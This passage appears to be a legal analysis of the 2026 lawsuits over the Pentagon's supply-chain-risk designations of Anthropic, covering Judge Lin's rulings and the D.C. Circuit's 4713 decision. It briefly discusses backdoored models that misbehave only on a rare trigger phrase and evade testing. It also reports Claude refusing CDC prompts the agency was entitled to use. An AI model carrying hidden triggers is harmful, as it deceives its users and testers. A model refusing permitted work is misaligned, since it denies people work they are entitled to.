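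A buyer can't inspect a model's weights the way an engineer inspects a bridge, and testers can try only a small share of the prompts that soldiers might type, so the buyer has to trust the developer to some extent. Anthropic had said that giving up its limits would betray its values, and it trains every new version of Claude. An official might reasonably worry that a company that had failed to get a limit into the contract would build it into the next model instead.

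Michael did much less to show that this was likely. He identified no technical way for Anthropic to disable Claude during an operation, and the company had none. A deployed model also doesn't drift by itself. Anthropic can change it only by training a replacement, which the Pentagon would test before using. Michael did not explain why those tests would miss a hidden bias. The worry about hidden behaviour also applies to every other AI company's models, so his case against Anthropic in particular rested on the company's conduct.

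Most of the conduct Michael described was bargaining and public argument. Any vendor that limits how customers use its product asks for terms stricter than the law. Complaining to journalists during a negotiation may well be bad manners, and Michael had some reason to feel that it undermined him, but it is poor evidence that a company would sabotage a weapon. The alleged approval role would matter more if Anthropic had demanded one, but Michael based that claim on the company's offer to consider exceptions by telephone.

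His emails also fit badly with the memorandum. On the morning of 4 March, two days after he called the risk "unacceptable", Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." If he feared that Anthropic might secretly tamper with its models, a signed contract should not have reassured him much, which weakens the possible defence that an agreement would have removed the danger.

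The threat to use the Defense Production Act raises a similar difficulty, because forcing a supplier to keep working would be an odd response to a fear that it might commit sabotage. The Pentagon could still consistently believe that Claude was valuable and that its maker was unreliable, since depending on an unreliable supplier is a real danger.

### What the measures cost

Civilian agencies reacted within hours of Trump's post. That Friday the General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's buying, suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform for federal staff and announced that it was removing the company from its main list of approved vendors. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and the State Department told staff "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". On Saturday the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude. The Treasury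 followed on Monday, and the Department of Veterans Affairs on Tuesday. The agency responsible for America's nuclear warheads issued stop-work orders. The Pentagon, which had called Anthropic a danger, was allowed to keep Claude for months because it used the model in classified work and needed time to replace it.

Anthropic told the US District Court for the Northern District of California that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about being associated with the company. Investors raised similar concerns. One partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. Trade associations told the court about terminated contracts and frozen partnerships.

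These accounts show widespread alarm but not how much business Anthropic lost, since customers who made anxious enquiries did not necessarily cancel. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* cited early reports that some defence contractors had stopped using Claude while others waited to see what happened.

If the designation and the related restrictions stood in full, Anthropic expected to lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the Pentagon. It put its total loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic had a strong incentive to choose a high figure because it was asking a court for relief. Nobody can check the forecast against events, because the court suspended the two posts and the Section 3252 designation on 26 March.

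If the Pentagon had only ended its agreement with Anthropic, the company would have lost at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. The forecast of "multiple billions" must mean at least $2 billion, which is ten times the value of the whole agreement and 20 times its value for one year.

Anthropic said in February that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, according to Legis1, a website that covers legislation. At that rate, the agreement brought in at most 0.7 percent of the company's revenue, so Anthropic could afford to lose it over a principle. A loss of $2 billion would have been 14 percent, and few companies would risk that much so readily.

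The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of the extra measures. The Pentagon also paid for Claude indirectly, through contractors such as Palantir, and as a customer it could have asked them to use a different model in its projects. It could therefore have ended some of the defence revenue that Anthropic feared losing without designating anyone, and the company's estimate did not separate that revenue from the rest. The dispute did not cripple Anthropic, whose revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year by May, but the court's order had lifted much of the pressure for most of that period.

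Direct sales to civilian agencies probably account for little of the forecast. The State Department, for example, had awarded Anthropic only $18,960 in 2026. The larger danger was that private companies selling to the government might drop Claude from all their work to be safe. Umbehr, the Kansas rubbish haulier, had lost only the county as a customer, but Hegseth, in his post, told Anthropic's other customers to leave as well.

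## The district court finds punishment, not purchasing, March to August 2026

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March 2026, because Congress requires challenges under Section 4713 to be filed directly in the federal appeals court in Washington. Its challenges to the two social media posts, the Section 3252 designation and the agencies' orders to drop Claude went to Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

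On 26 March, Lin granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that depends largely on which side will probably win. On 27 August, she issued a 59-page judgment that decided most of the case for Anthropic without a trial because the two sides agreed on the facts that mattered.

In *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, the March opinion, Lin considered only whether the government broke the law when it did more than stop buying from Anthropic. She declined to say whether the Pentagon or the company had the better view of AI in war. At the hearing, the government's lawyer agreed that Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic had "absolutely no legal effect at all". When Lin asked why Hegseth had announced it, the lawyer answered, "I don't know." But the government would not agree to an order against the ban, so Lin imposed one. By then three deals worth more than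 $180 million had collapsed just before closing, and Anthropic had no way to recover such losses from the government.

### Speech about a contract

Lin countered the government's argument that the case involved no speech by pointing to Amodei's public statements. Amodei had published a long essay in January warning of "AI-enabled totalitarianism", given the New York Times an interview on the same subject in February, and explained the company's refusal on 26 February.

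Lin relied on two Supreme Court decisions to show that speech does not lose its protection because it is linked to business. In a 2018 case about public-sector unions, the justices recognised that bargaining with a government can raise matters of great public concern, such as how much a state spends on its workers. In *Vullo*, the case about the gun group's insurers, they refused to treat pressure on business relationships as unrelated to speech.

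In March Lin left open whether private negotiations alone could count as protected speech. In August she wrote that Anthropic was engaging in protected speech when it explained its limits to the Pentagon "privately and publicly". This could help a vendor that argues its case only in private. But Lin protected what Anthropic said about its limits and did not hold that a contractual limit is itself speech, so a vendor that refuses a clause without giving reasons would gain little from her ruling.

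The government did not dispute that its measures would frighten an ordinary company out of speaking, so the remaining question was its motive. Hegseth had complained in his post of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and both he and Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Lin thought "strong-arm" referred to public pressure rather than hard bargaining, because the private talks had been polite and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon change vendors. Michael's memorandum supported that reading, since one of his reasons for distrusting Anthropic was that it had "opted to publicly spat with DoW".

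### Whether the government would have done it anyway

Suppose a manager sacks an employee the day after she criticises him in the local paper, and then says she was always late. He has to show that he would have sacked her for lateness even if she had not criticised him, not just that he could have.

In March the government argued that it would not have acted against Anthropic if the company had accepted the Pentagon's term. Lin said the right question was instead what officials would have done if Anthropic had refused the term and kept quiet. By the summer the government was arguing that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk even then.

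Lin did not believe the government's explanation. Anthropic's limits had applied throughout the Pentagon's use of Claude, while the company passed its security vetting and officials praised it. The government's records contained no mention of a supply chain risk until newspapers had reported the dispute. The government's lawyers also now said that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said, and Lin concluded from this that signing would not have protected the company.

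The government replied that if it had wanted to punish speech, the Pentagon would not have kept negotiating after Amodei's statement. Lin thought the record showed Michael trading drafts with Amodei and expecting a deal while Hegseth and Trump made a public example of the company. Officials might well have signed a deal quietly once the punishment was over.

This is the part of the judgment most open to attack. Hegseth made his threat on 24 February, two days before Amodei publicly refused, and told him the company could avoid it by accepting the term. That suggests the refusal mattered a great deal, although press coverage of the dispute had begun in January. Lin's point about signing is also weaker than it looks, because a refusal can make a customer start to fear tampering even if a later signature would not remove the fear.

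But the government had to prove that it would have acted just as severely against a vendor that had stayed silent. Nothing in its records suggests that it would have barred such a vendor from every federal agency and told defence contractors to stop dealing with it.

### Sovereign power, and the more lenient test

The government wanted Lin to use the balancing test from *Umbehr*, the Kansas rubbish haulier's case, which gives officials more latitude when they act as customers. She discussed the test at length at a hearing on 30 July, which the legal journalist Roger Parloff (2026) followed live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. Lin gave the hypothetical example of a government billboard warning everyone not to do business with a certain drone company. James Harlow of the Justice Department conceded that this would be closer to regulation than to contracting. He also objected that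 the word "sovereign" was imprecise, since everything a government does is sovereign in some sense.

Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, suggested using procurement law to distinguish purchasing from punishment. That law already covers what a government does as an ordinary customer, and the administration had not used it.

Lin held that the lenient test did not apply because the measures were an exercise of sovereign power. They permanently barred Anthropic from every other agency and forbade other companies to trade with it, which a customer does not do by ending a contract. She also thought that making a public example of Anthropic was a form of regulation, because it was meant to influence other AI companies and contractors. This last reason is weaker than the others, since any well-publicised dismissal deters other employees, and Harlow had argued that a message aimed at other contractors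 still falls under the lenient test.

Because Lin judged the measures together, she did not say how she would classify a Section 3252 designation issued without the posts or the boycott. Such a designation would look more like a customer's decision about its own systems, and a more careful official would probably issue one that way.

She applied the lenient test anyway, and Anthropic still won. She agreed that the government's interest in national security was weighty, but the measures went far beyond it. Under Trump's order, for example, the National Endowment for the Arts could not have used Claude to design its website.

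The government's other dealings with Anthropic did not help its case. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model for defensive cybersecurity work, and White House officials held talks with the company about working together on it. According to news reports, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. When Lin asked in July whether agencies had expanded their use of Claude, Harlow said he was not authorised to answer substantively. Officials' actions in April are only indirect evidence of their beliefs in March. A government may also decide that a very useful tool is worth some risk, but the government produced no evidence that anyone had reasoned this way.

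The government's best precedent was a 2026 decision in which the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from Lin's court, upheld a presidential order that federal unions had challenged as retaliation. In that case, the hostile remarks appeared in a sheet of talking points, and the judges found that the president would have issued the order regardless. Lin distinguished the case because Trump and Hegseth had put the insults into the orders themselves. The distinction is sound, but the main lesson for future officials is to leave insults out of their orders.

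Lin was also troubled by how far the government's argument might go. She asked whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. Harlow would not say this was unconstitutional.

### Why Anthropic should have had notice first

A company is entitled to a hearing when the government both damages its reputation and takes away a legal right. Lin found that the government had done both to Anthropic, by labelling it an adversary and by denying it the right to compete for federal work on the same terms as everyone else.

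She drew heavily on a ruling the federal appeals court in Washington had issued nine days earlier about Hesai, a company the Pentagon had put on a public list of "Chinese military companies". Under that ruling, the government must tell such a company what it is planning, disclose the unclassified evidence and allow a written reply, unless it can show a particular need for haste.

The government answered that Anthropic could ask the Pentagon to reconsider, or sue, but both remedies come after the damage. Officials can sometimes act before hearing from the other side, as when they freeze a suspected terrorist group's money so the group can't move it. The Pentagon had no such urgency, since it had used Claude under the same limits for about a year and gave itself six months to remove the model. Secrecy did not justify acting first either, because the government later filed its entire administrative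 record on the court's public docket.

Lin accepted that the Pentagon can often use Section 3252 without warning, particularly against foreign adversaries who have no right to due process. She objected to using it without warning against an American company with a large federal business when there was no emergency. Notice would have been fair, and it would also have let Anthropic correct a basic mistake about how its product works.

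### Who controls a deployed model

Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public sector business, told the court that Anthropic has no access to a model after delivering it to the Pentagon or a contractor. He said the model does not change after delivery and may run on a classified system with no connection to outside networks.

Anthropic also cannot patch a model as it would ordinary software. Each new version replaces the old one completely, after the Pentagon and its cloud providers run their own tests. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its answers with a baseline and with what people would say. They tested new versions this way in June and November 2025. Anthropic does not supervise the tests and only responds to questions and requests.

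On 17 March Michael told the court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later, after Ramasamy explained that they couldn't, Michael filed a second declaration that omitted the claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer the government told Lin that real-time access had never been its "true concern". She treated the change as a sign that officials were looking for reasons to support a decision they had already made.

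The remaining theory, that Anthropic might poison a future model, is more serious. Harlow argued that a buyer can take a rifle apart to check that it meets the specification, but nobody can do that with a frontier model, and every new version gives the vendor another chance to add an undisclosed restriction. He gave the example of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude had refused prompts that the agency was entitled to use; similar refusals in a war could get people killed.

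Lin replied that a drone maker could also hide something in the software of its next shipment. The public health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and the record contained no sign that the agency suspected malice. The Pentagon had started auditing the Anthropic software it already had, but it did not claim to have found any tampering and offered no evidence that its tests would miss a vulnerability.

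Testing can't fully settle the matter, since a model trained to misbehave only when it sees one rare phrase could pass every test that leaves the phrase out. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. It distinguished Anthropic from other developers on the ground that officials no longer trusted the company.

### What Section 3252 covers

Section 3252 targets an "adversary" that might "sabotage" a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it or "otherwise subvert" it. Michael argued in his memorandum that Anthropic met this definition because its restrictive terms would give the company an "operational veto".

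Lin disagreed. The words describe covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a system, whereas a usage limit is a term the customer can read before signing. "Subvert" might cover more if it stood alone, but here it ends a list of things a saboteur does in secret. The law's history supports her reading. In 2010 the Senate committee behind it worried about suppliers introducing "counterfeit or malicious code", and two years later the Pentagon's instructions described the threat as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

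In March Lin assumed, without deciding, that an American company can be an "adversary", and in August she still did not rule it out. An American vendor that officials caught hiding code might therefore qualify, but a vendor does not become an adversary by asking awkward questions and refusing a clause. Mongan said at the July hearing that a real saboteur would promise the Pentagon whatever it wanted and then carry out the sabotage.

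The government asked for deference, arguing that predicting threats to its supply chain is part of the Pentagon's expertise. Harlow accepted that officials needed specific facts to justify their distrust. He cited Anthropic's refusal of the term, its public statements, and the executive's question to a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. "Why would you ask the question?" he said, in Parloff's paraphrase. Lin thought these facts could not support a suspicion of secret sabotage, even with the greatest deference.

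The government had a stronger argument about subcontractors. It argued that if the Pentagon merely stopped buying from Anthropic, Claude could still reach Pentagon systems through another company's product. Lin answered that Michael had not mentioned this problem in his memorandum, and that procurement rules already restrict subcontracts above $45,000 with companies that the government has debarred. But that rule exempts commercial products sold off the shelf, which might include some uses of Claude. Existing rules may therefore leave a real gap, but the Pentagon would need to fill it with a measure narrower than a finding that its supplier is an adversary.

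Hegseth also skipped two of the safeguards that Congress and the Pentagon had set up as substitutes for a hearing. He sent congressional committees six identical letters that lacked the legally required discussion of less intrusive measures. Michael wrote the risk assessment while he was negotiating the contract with Amodei, although Pentagon rules assign that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. He said his office had taken over such work on AI in a reorganisation, but he did not say that anyone had amended the rule.

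That matters because a negotiator can use a threat as leverage. An intelligence official with no stake in the contract might have asked whether Anthropic could access a deployed model.

The government argued that these errors were harmless because Hegseth was committed to his decision anyway. Lin refused to assume that he would have decided the same way with fuller information. She also noted that officials finished the paperwork within two business days of Hegseth's post. She concluded that the stated reasons were probably a pretext, which made the designation arbitrary as well as outside the statute.

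### Whether lost trust is enough

Fox News reported in March that Lin's injunction had started a debate over whether judges were moving into national security decisions. The America First Policy Institute's April brief supporting the government opposed letting private companies "dictate the terms of war" (O’Neill, 2026, *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*). The day after the August judgment, Thayer agreed with Lin that the government cannot end judicial review just by mentioning national security, but he thought she had given too little weight to the uncertainty that a vendor's limits create for the military.

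There is a good argument for this. An army that depends on a supplier it does not trust already has a security problem, even if it cannot prove that the supplier means harm. If officials must wait for evidence of sabotage, they may get it during a battle. Commanders may also hesitate to rely on a tool if they suspect it will refuse an order, and that hesitation does harm even if the suspicion is wrong.

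This is a strong reason for the Pentagon to stop using Claude, which Lin never prevented, but a poor one for the Treasury to stop, or for an aircraft maker to stop using it in its civilian business. If an official's distrust were enough to satisfy Section 3252, Congress's definition would not limit officials, because any official who wanted to exclude a supplier could say he had stopped trusting it.

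### What Lin left alone

MeriTalk noted that the Pentagon could still end its relationship with Anthropic by lawful means. Harlow told the court in July that the department would finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September. Most other agencies had kept working with the company after the March injunction, according to Mongan, although two had paused their contracts.

Anthropic lost on one of its main claims, which relied on the 1952 steel seizure case to argue that Trump had no authority from Congress or the Constitution to order every agency to drop a vendor. Lin found the argument insufficient because Anthropic had mentioned four procurement statutes only in passing and because, under a 1994 Supreme Court decision, a claim that a president has exceeded a statute is not automatically a constitutional claim. She therefore did not decide whether a president may ever give such an order.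 She ruled only that agencies could not carry out this one, because it punished speech and came without notice.

Lin also did not rule on Anthropic's argument that the government had discriminated against its viewpoint, because she had already found retaliation. That argument might have protected a company even where officials had acted against it for some reason other than revenge.

The government asked Lin to send the designation back to the Pentagon for correction while leaving it in force. Harlow predicted that the department would fix any faults and reach the same decision. Lin refused because better paperwork could not bring Anthropic's conduct within the statute. She said she would cancel the designation and issue a permanent injunction in a separate order. She also denied the government's request to suspend that injunction for a week.

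On 3 September Michael wrote that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). He could have written this without defying the court, because Lin had no power over the separate Section 4713 designation. The law firm Jones Walker's analysis by Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026), *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"*, makes the same point in its title, which refers to the designation that the ruling "leaves standing".

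The government appealed the March injunction on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency suspension. Both sides then asked the Ninth Circuit to pause that appeal until the appeals court in Washington ruled on Section 4713, and it was still paused when Lin gave judgment in August. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal the August judgment too. The Washington court ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

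## The appeals court upholds exclusion under a broader law, April to December 2026

Judge Lin's rulings left the Section 4713 exclusion in place because only the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, could review it. Three of its judges, Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, heard the case. They refused to suspend the exclusion in April and upheld it in September by two votes to one.

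### The refusal of a stay

On 11 March Anthropic asked for a stay, an order suspending the exclusion until the judges could decide whether it was lawful. In deciding whether to grant a stay, a court considers how likely the applicant is to win, whether the applicant would suffer irreparable harm without one, and how a stay would affect the other side and the public. The judges refused the stay in an unsigned order on 8 April, without saying who was likely to win. They called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and had found almost no precedent on them.

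The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover, particularly if other agencies copied the Pentagon. But they considered the harm behind its constitutional claims mainly financial too. They thought a hearing was valuable to the company only as a way to save contracts, and found that Anthropic had not shown it had become afraid to speak. They also doubted that the losses would be very large. Amodei had publicly said that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, and had told his staff that the public saw them "as the heroes" and that their app was second in the App Store.

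The judges weighed this against the danger of "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains AI during "an active military conflict". They thought a stay would force the armed forces to keep dealing with a vendor they did not want. But the Pentagon could stop using Claude without a designation, and it had itself told Anthropic to keep supplying the model for up to six months. Anthropic pointed out this contradiction in its motion, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. A stay would mainly have let contractors use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The judges had a better argument on that point, since the department would have needed some other way to keep a product it did not trust out of its suppliers' work.

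The appeals court was also considering a much narrower measure than the boycott Lin had suspended 13 days earlier. The court said the exclusion left contractors free to use Claude for any customer other than the Pentagon.

The judges agreed to hear the case quickly and gave both sides three questions to answer. Two were about whether the court had the power to hear the case yet, and the third was whether Anthropic could affect how its models worked "before or after" delivering them. The law firm Jones Walker noted that Lin had already found, on unrebutted evidence, that the company could not affect a deployed model. But the judges were also asking about the period before delivery, when Anthropic plainly controls Claude.

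### From the hearing to the decision

Each side had 15 minutes to argue on 19 May, and reporters disagreed about how it went. Courthouse News' *DC Circuit slams Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic as overreach* predicted that the judges would probably find the Pentagon had exceeded its authority. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), which turned out to be right, reported that Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, had questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth.

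On 3 June Hegseth rejected Anthropic's request to reconsider the exclusion. The company then filed a second petition, which Foretek (2026) called "protective" in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*. The second petition kept the government from objecting that Anthropic had challenged only the March decision. The judges joined the two petitions and asked for another round of briefs, which Henderson thought unnecessary.

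Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic, including ones from 149 former judges, retired military officers, and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google. One brief, from Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, supported the government. But the government won on 25 September (192 F.4th 537).

### Judge Katsas's reasoning

Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, had to interpret "supply chain risk" in Section 4713. The statute defines it as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation, so as to deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate what it does. Katsas held that a person can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he wrote that he had no reason to doubt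 Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote "kill switch" that it could use to manipulate anything. Katsas answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This is a good answer to the point about remote access, because a department that wants current models has to keep accepting new ones, and the vendor decides how to train them.

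It is less convincing as an account of this dispute. The two sides had disagreed about contract terms, and Lin had found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two disputed limits. The April order mentioned built-in "safeguards" in Claude against uses that Anthropic considers harmful, but did not connect them to those limits. By the summer the government said it was worried about what Anthropic might build into future versions. Section 4713 covers what a person "may" do, so a prediction can be enough, and judges usually defer to the Pentagon's predictions about security. But every AI developer, including those that accepted "all lawful uses", trains every version of its model. If training counts as manipulation, any of them could fall within the definition, and the difference between Anthropic and its competitors depends on which companies officials trust.

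Before excluding a supplier, an agency head must also find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. One such measure would have been to bar Claude only from work that might involve surveillance or weapons. Katsas held that Hegseth could instead make "a clean break" to avoid the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining every use of Claude by every main contractor. A department with thousands of suppliers has good reason to want a simple rule. But a total ban is nearly always quicker to write than a partial one, so if speed and simplicity are enough to justify it, this requirement will rarely prevent an exclusion.

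Anthropic also complained that the Pentagon had skipped the usual notice by invoking the exception in the U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks* for "an urgent national security interest". Katsas held that any error in using the exception was harmless. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting material on 19 March, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had refused to change his mind on 3 June. Because Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge", it could not show that an earlier chance to object would have helped. Katsas also rejected the constitutional claim, reasoning that the need to act quickly allowed the Pentagon to hear from Anthropic afterwards.

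Courts often overlook a procedural mistake that made no difference, and it is hard to imagine Hegseth deciding differently in April. But by June he had publicly denounced Anthropic, ordered its removal and defended the order in court for three months. His refusal to reverse himself then is poor evidence of what a hearing might have achieved before he committed himself. An agency that wanted to avoid giving notice could likewise exclude the supplier, reject its complaint, and cite the rejection to show that notice would have been useless.

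Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's advocacy about AI safety but found that this advocacy had not caused the exclusion. He wrote that the Pentagon acted because the company refused "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not because it supported more regulation of AI.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson thought Katsas had taken "manipulate" out of context. The word comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and judges often interpret a general word in a list by the specific words around it. Henderson concluded that a supplier "manipulates" a product in this sense only through intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. Anthropic had put its limits in a document that the Pentagon could read, and had argued about them with the department for months. She wrote that the law was not meant to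 cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

Her reading keeps the other verbs from being redundant. If any deliberate influence over a product counts as manipulation, Congress had no need to mention sabotage, and the word "maliciously" adds nothing. Kevin Frazier (2026) made a related objection in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, written for Lawfare. He argued that the majority had relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's own words described a different kind of threat.

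Katsas's best reply is that Congress changed its wording. In 2010 it wrote Section 3252 about an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system. In 2018 it wrote "any person" and "manipulate", and legislators who choose new words usually want a new result. Extracting data, which is also on the 2018 list, does not always involve malice either. But "any person" only establishes who can pose a risk. Henderson could accept that Congress wanted to cover an American saboteur without accepting that it wanted to cover a vendor who openly refuses a clause. The text allows either reading, but Henderson's seems better, mainly because Katsas's leaves so little outside the definition.

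She also said that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat". When an ordinary customer threatens to buy elsewhere, the vendor can decide whether keeping that customer is worth the concession. A designation also costs the vendor its sales to every contractor that might have used its product in Pentagon work. Thayer, for the government, agreed that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business". That freedom is harder to exercise if declining the Pentagon's terms can also exclude a company from other companies' contracts.

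### One set of facts, two statutes

Just Security, a site about national security law, quoted the definition in Section 3252 when Hegseth first threatened to use the statute. The table compares Section 3252 with Section 4713.

| | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The defence secretary and a few other officials | The head of any federal agency |
| What it protects | National security systems | Ordinary information technology as well |
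| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person may do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" the system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product |
| Notice to the supplier | None required by the statute | Normally 30 days to object, but afterwards if the matter is urgent |
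| Where a supplier can sue | A district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, 25 September |

If Anthropic trained its next model to refuse a military task, Section 3252 would apply only if the government had grounds to think that an adversary might do this covertly. Lin found only a vendor that argued openly. Under Katsas's reading of Section 4713, Anthropic is a person, training is manipulation, and a refusal denies the Pentagon part of what the product can do. The government would not have to prove that Anthropic meant harm. Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under Section 3252's narrower definition, so both courts could be right about what counts as a risk.

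It is harder for both judges to be right about the officials' motives, because the same First Amendment applies in San Francisco and Washington. Lin found that Hegseth wanted to punish speech, while Katsas found that he was reacting to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. They differed partly because they described the speech differently. Katsas considered Anthropic's "support for greater governmental regulation of AI technology", which a company can voice for years without connection to a contract. Lin considered Anthropic's explanation of why it was refusing the Pentagon's term, which is much harder to separate from the refusal.

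The judges therefore asked different questions about causation. Lin required the government to prove that it would have treated a vendor just as harshly if the vendor had refused and kept quiet. Katsas found no link between the speech and the exclusion, so the government had nothing further to prove.

Lin and Katsas also disagreed partly because they were reviewing different measures. Lin had to consider Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings. The refusal of a clause in a Pentagon contract explains neither of those, though it explains an exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain fairly well. But Lin also ruled against the Section 3252 designation, which Hegseth had issued on the same day as the exclusion Katsas upheld, and for much the same reasons. Katsas was probably right that the refusal was the main cause. It is harder to defend finding no causal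 link at all to Anthropic's public quarrel with the Pentagon, since Michael had listed that quarrel among his reasons for distrusting the company.

The courts also disagreed about whether the Pentagon could act before hearing from Anthropic. Lin, relying on the Constitution alone, had found no emergency, but Katsas applied the same constitutional guarantee and found enough urgency to justify acting first. Lin's view is stronger, because a 30-day notice period starting on 3 March would have ended in early April, and the Pentagon had given itself until September to remove the software. If officials were worried about a new version arriving in the meantime, they could have declined to install it.

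### A seller of satellite images

Katsas was writing about a frontier model, but Section 4713 applies to information technology in general. Suppose a company sells satellite images to the Pentagon under a licence that forbids using them to track refugees. The Pentagon asks for "any lawful use" and the company openly refuses. The department's power to treat the company as a supply chain risk would depend on how the company delivers its images. The table shows the likely result under each judge's reading.

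| How the company delivers its images | Katsas's reading | Henderson's reading |
|---|---|---|
| It sends every image unaltered and relies on the licence | Doubtful, unless a licence term can itself be manipulation | Not a risk |
| It sends unaltered images, but updates its processing software every month and could start blurring refugee camps | Probably a risk | Not a risk without some reason to expect deception |
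| It blurs the camps and says so | A risk | Not a risk |
| It promises not to blur the camps and secretly does | A risk | A risk |

A company that sends unaltered photographs has the best defence under Katsas's reading, because his argument about Claude depended on training, which photographs don't involve. But many technology suppliers regularly update their products, including mapping software, radios and translation programs. Any of them could use an update to restrict its product, and if a supplier refused a contract clause, officials would have a reason to suspect that it might.

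Katsas's result has some merit when the company openly blurs the camps, because incomplete pictures are a supply problem for soldiers whether the supplier is a spy or a humanitarian. But the Pentagon could deal with that problem by buying unblurred images and requiring its contractors to do the same for Pentagon work, without finding that the company endangered national security.

*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), called the ruling "troubling" and warned of more uncertainty for contractors. CCIA represents technology companies and had joined a brief for Anthropic, so its alarm is no surprise, but it is right about the uncertainty. A lawyer advising the satellite company could not confidently tell it which licence terms were safe to insist on. The statute still requires a joint recommendation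 from two senior officials and a written decision, and a supplier can still go to court. Those steps would protect suppliers better if the majority had not excused the missing notice and accepted such a broad definition.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before all its active judges (*en banc*). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) describes four arguments.

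Anthropic argued that Katsas's definition gives the defence secretary and other agency heads "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even where nobody has shown hostility or bad motive. It also objected that Hegseth had claimed urgency in "a single conclusory sentence", and that the court should not have treated the lack of notice as harmless. To support its free speech argument, it cited Hegseth's public insults, including "defective altruism", and Lin's finding of direct evidence that the company's speech had motivated the parallel designation.

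Anthropic's due process argument is probably the most likely to interest the other judges, because it alleges a conflict with the D.C. Circuit's own precedents, and appeals courts rehear cases partly to keep their panels consistent. According to Anthropic, those precedents require notice before a national security designation unless the government shows a particular need to act first. The company complained that it had received "less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations". The conflict with Lin's ruling is a weaker ground for rehearing, because she sits in another circuit and was partly applying a different statute.

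A rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit needs the votes of a majority of its eleven active judges. Democratic presidents appointed seven of them. Samuel Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In June, a majority had also voted to rehear *In re Donald J. Trump* (2026).

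Three cases in eight years is not many, and the full court grants very few requests for rehearing. Some judges who dislike Katsas's reasoning may still be reluctant to intervene in military purchasing or prefer to leave the matter to the Supreme Court. But the Supreme Court often waits until appeals courts disagree about a law before taking a case, and no other appeals court can hear a challenge under Section 4713. If the full court does nothing, Katsas's definition could govern every federal agency for years. That is a good reason to grant the request, and Morse's prediction seems reasonable.

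The request was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November, and the Pentagon declined to comment on it. The Pentagon had told Lin in July that it would finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September. If it kept to that schedule, it was no longer using Claude when Morse wrote. If Anthropic won, other contractors could use Claude in their Pentagon work unless the department told them not to, but the Pentagon would not have to buy Claude again.

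## New rules in 2026 for developers and for government buyers

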